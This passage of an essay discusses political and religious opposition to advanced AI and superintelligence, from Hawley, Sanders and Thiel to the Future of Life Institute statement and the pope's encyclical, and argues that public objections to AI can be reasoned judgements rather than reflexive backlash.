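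In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley told a conference of national conservatives that Americanism and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. But his bills addressed more ordinary concerns. One would ban AI companions for children, and another would make companies report how many jobs they had cut because of AI. This suggests that radical talk gives politicians something to campaign against, but that they still expect voters to care more about children and jobs.

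Advocates can make themselves look like villains. In the same interview with Douthat, Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He said yes, but the pause circulated widely online. A speaker who has spent years thinking about posthuman minds may find the question ambiguous, but most listeners don't, and they will remember the pause better than any explanation that follows.

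On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has objected mainly to the power of billionaires and the loss of jobs. In December 2025 he called for a halt to new data centres, and nine months later he proposed to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Bannon signed it, as did the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. They probably disagree about much else, including religion, so the campaign doesn't depend on any one account of what is wrong with the technology.

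### When opposition is a reasonable judgement

A person might understand what an advocate proposes and reject it for good reasons. The word "backlash" obscures this by making opposition sound like a reflex, and Yudkowsky encouraged that impression in his plan by calling opponents technophobes and tracing some of their reactions to television. Suppose a company tells a town that AI will probably replace most workers, that nobody knows how those workers will earn a living, and that there is a small chance everyone will die. If the town then votes against the company's data centre, its residents may have listened more carefully than people who were indifferent to the message.

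A speaker can usually learn something from what people object to. If they object because they think AI will abolish religion, and the speaker doesn't expect that, they have misunderstood and the speaker can say so. If they object because they don't want to live forever, the speaker can explain that nobody would have to, if that is true. If they object because a handful of companies would control the most powerful technology in history, they may be right, and better presentation can't remove that objection, though a different plan might.

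People who want AI slowed down want the public to oppose it. OSV News quotes the pope's call for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", which is close to what many campaigners want. But campaigners could lose religious allies who already agree about the danger if they tell them that the soul is a superstition, or that the only good future is one among the stars.

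Even some people who build AI now ask for religious scrutiny. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the pope's encyclical. He said AI companies have incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked religious communities, scholars and governments to scrutinise them. RNS notes that Anthropic has been trying to brand itself as ethical, so a sceptic could call his appearance good publicity. But he was asking for attention from an audience that Yudkowsky's plan had hoped to avoid, and that audience could conclude that his company should slow down.
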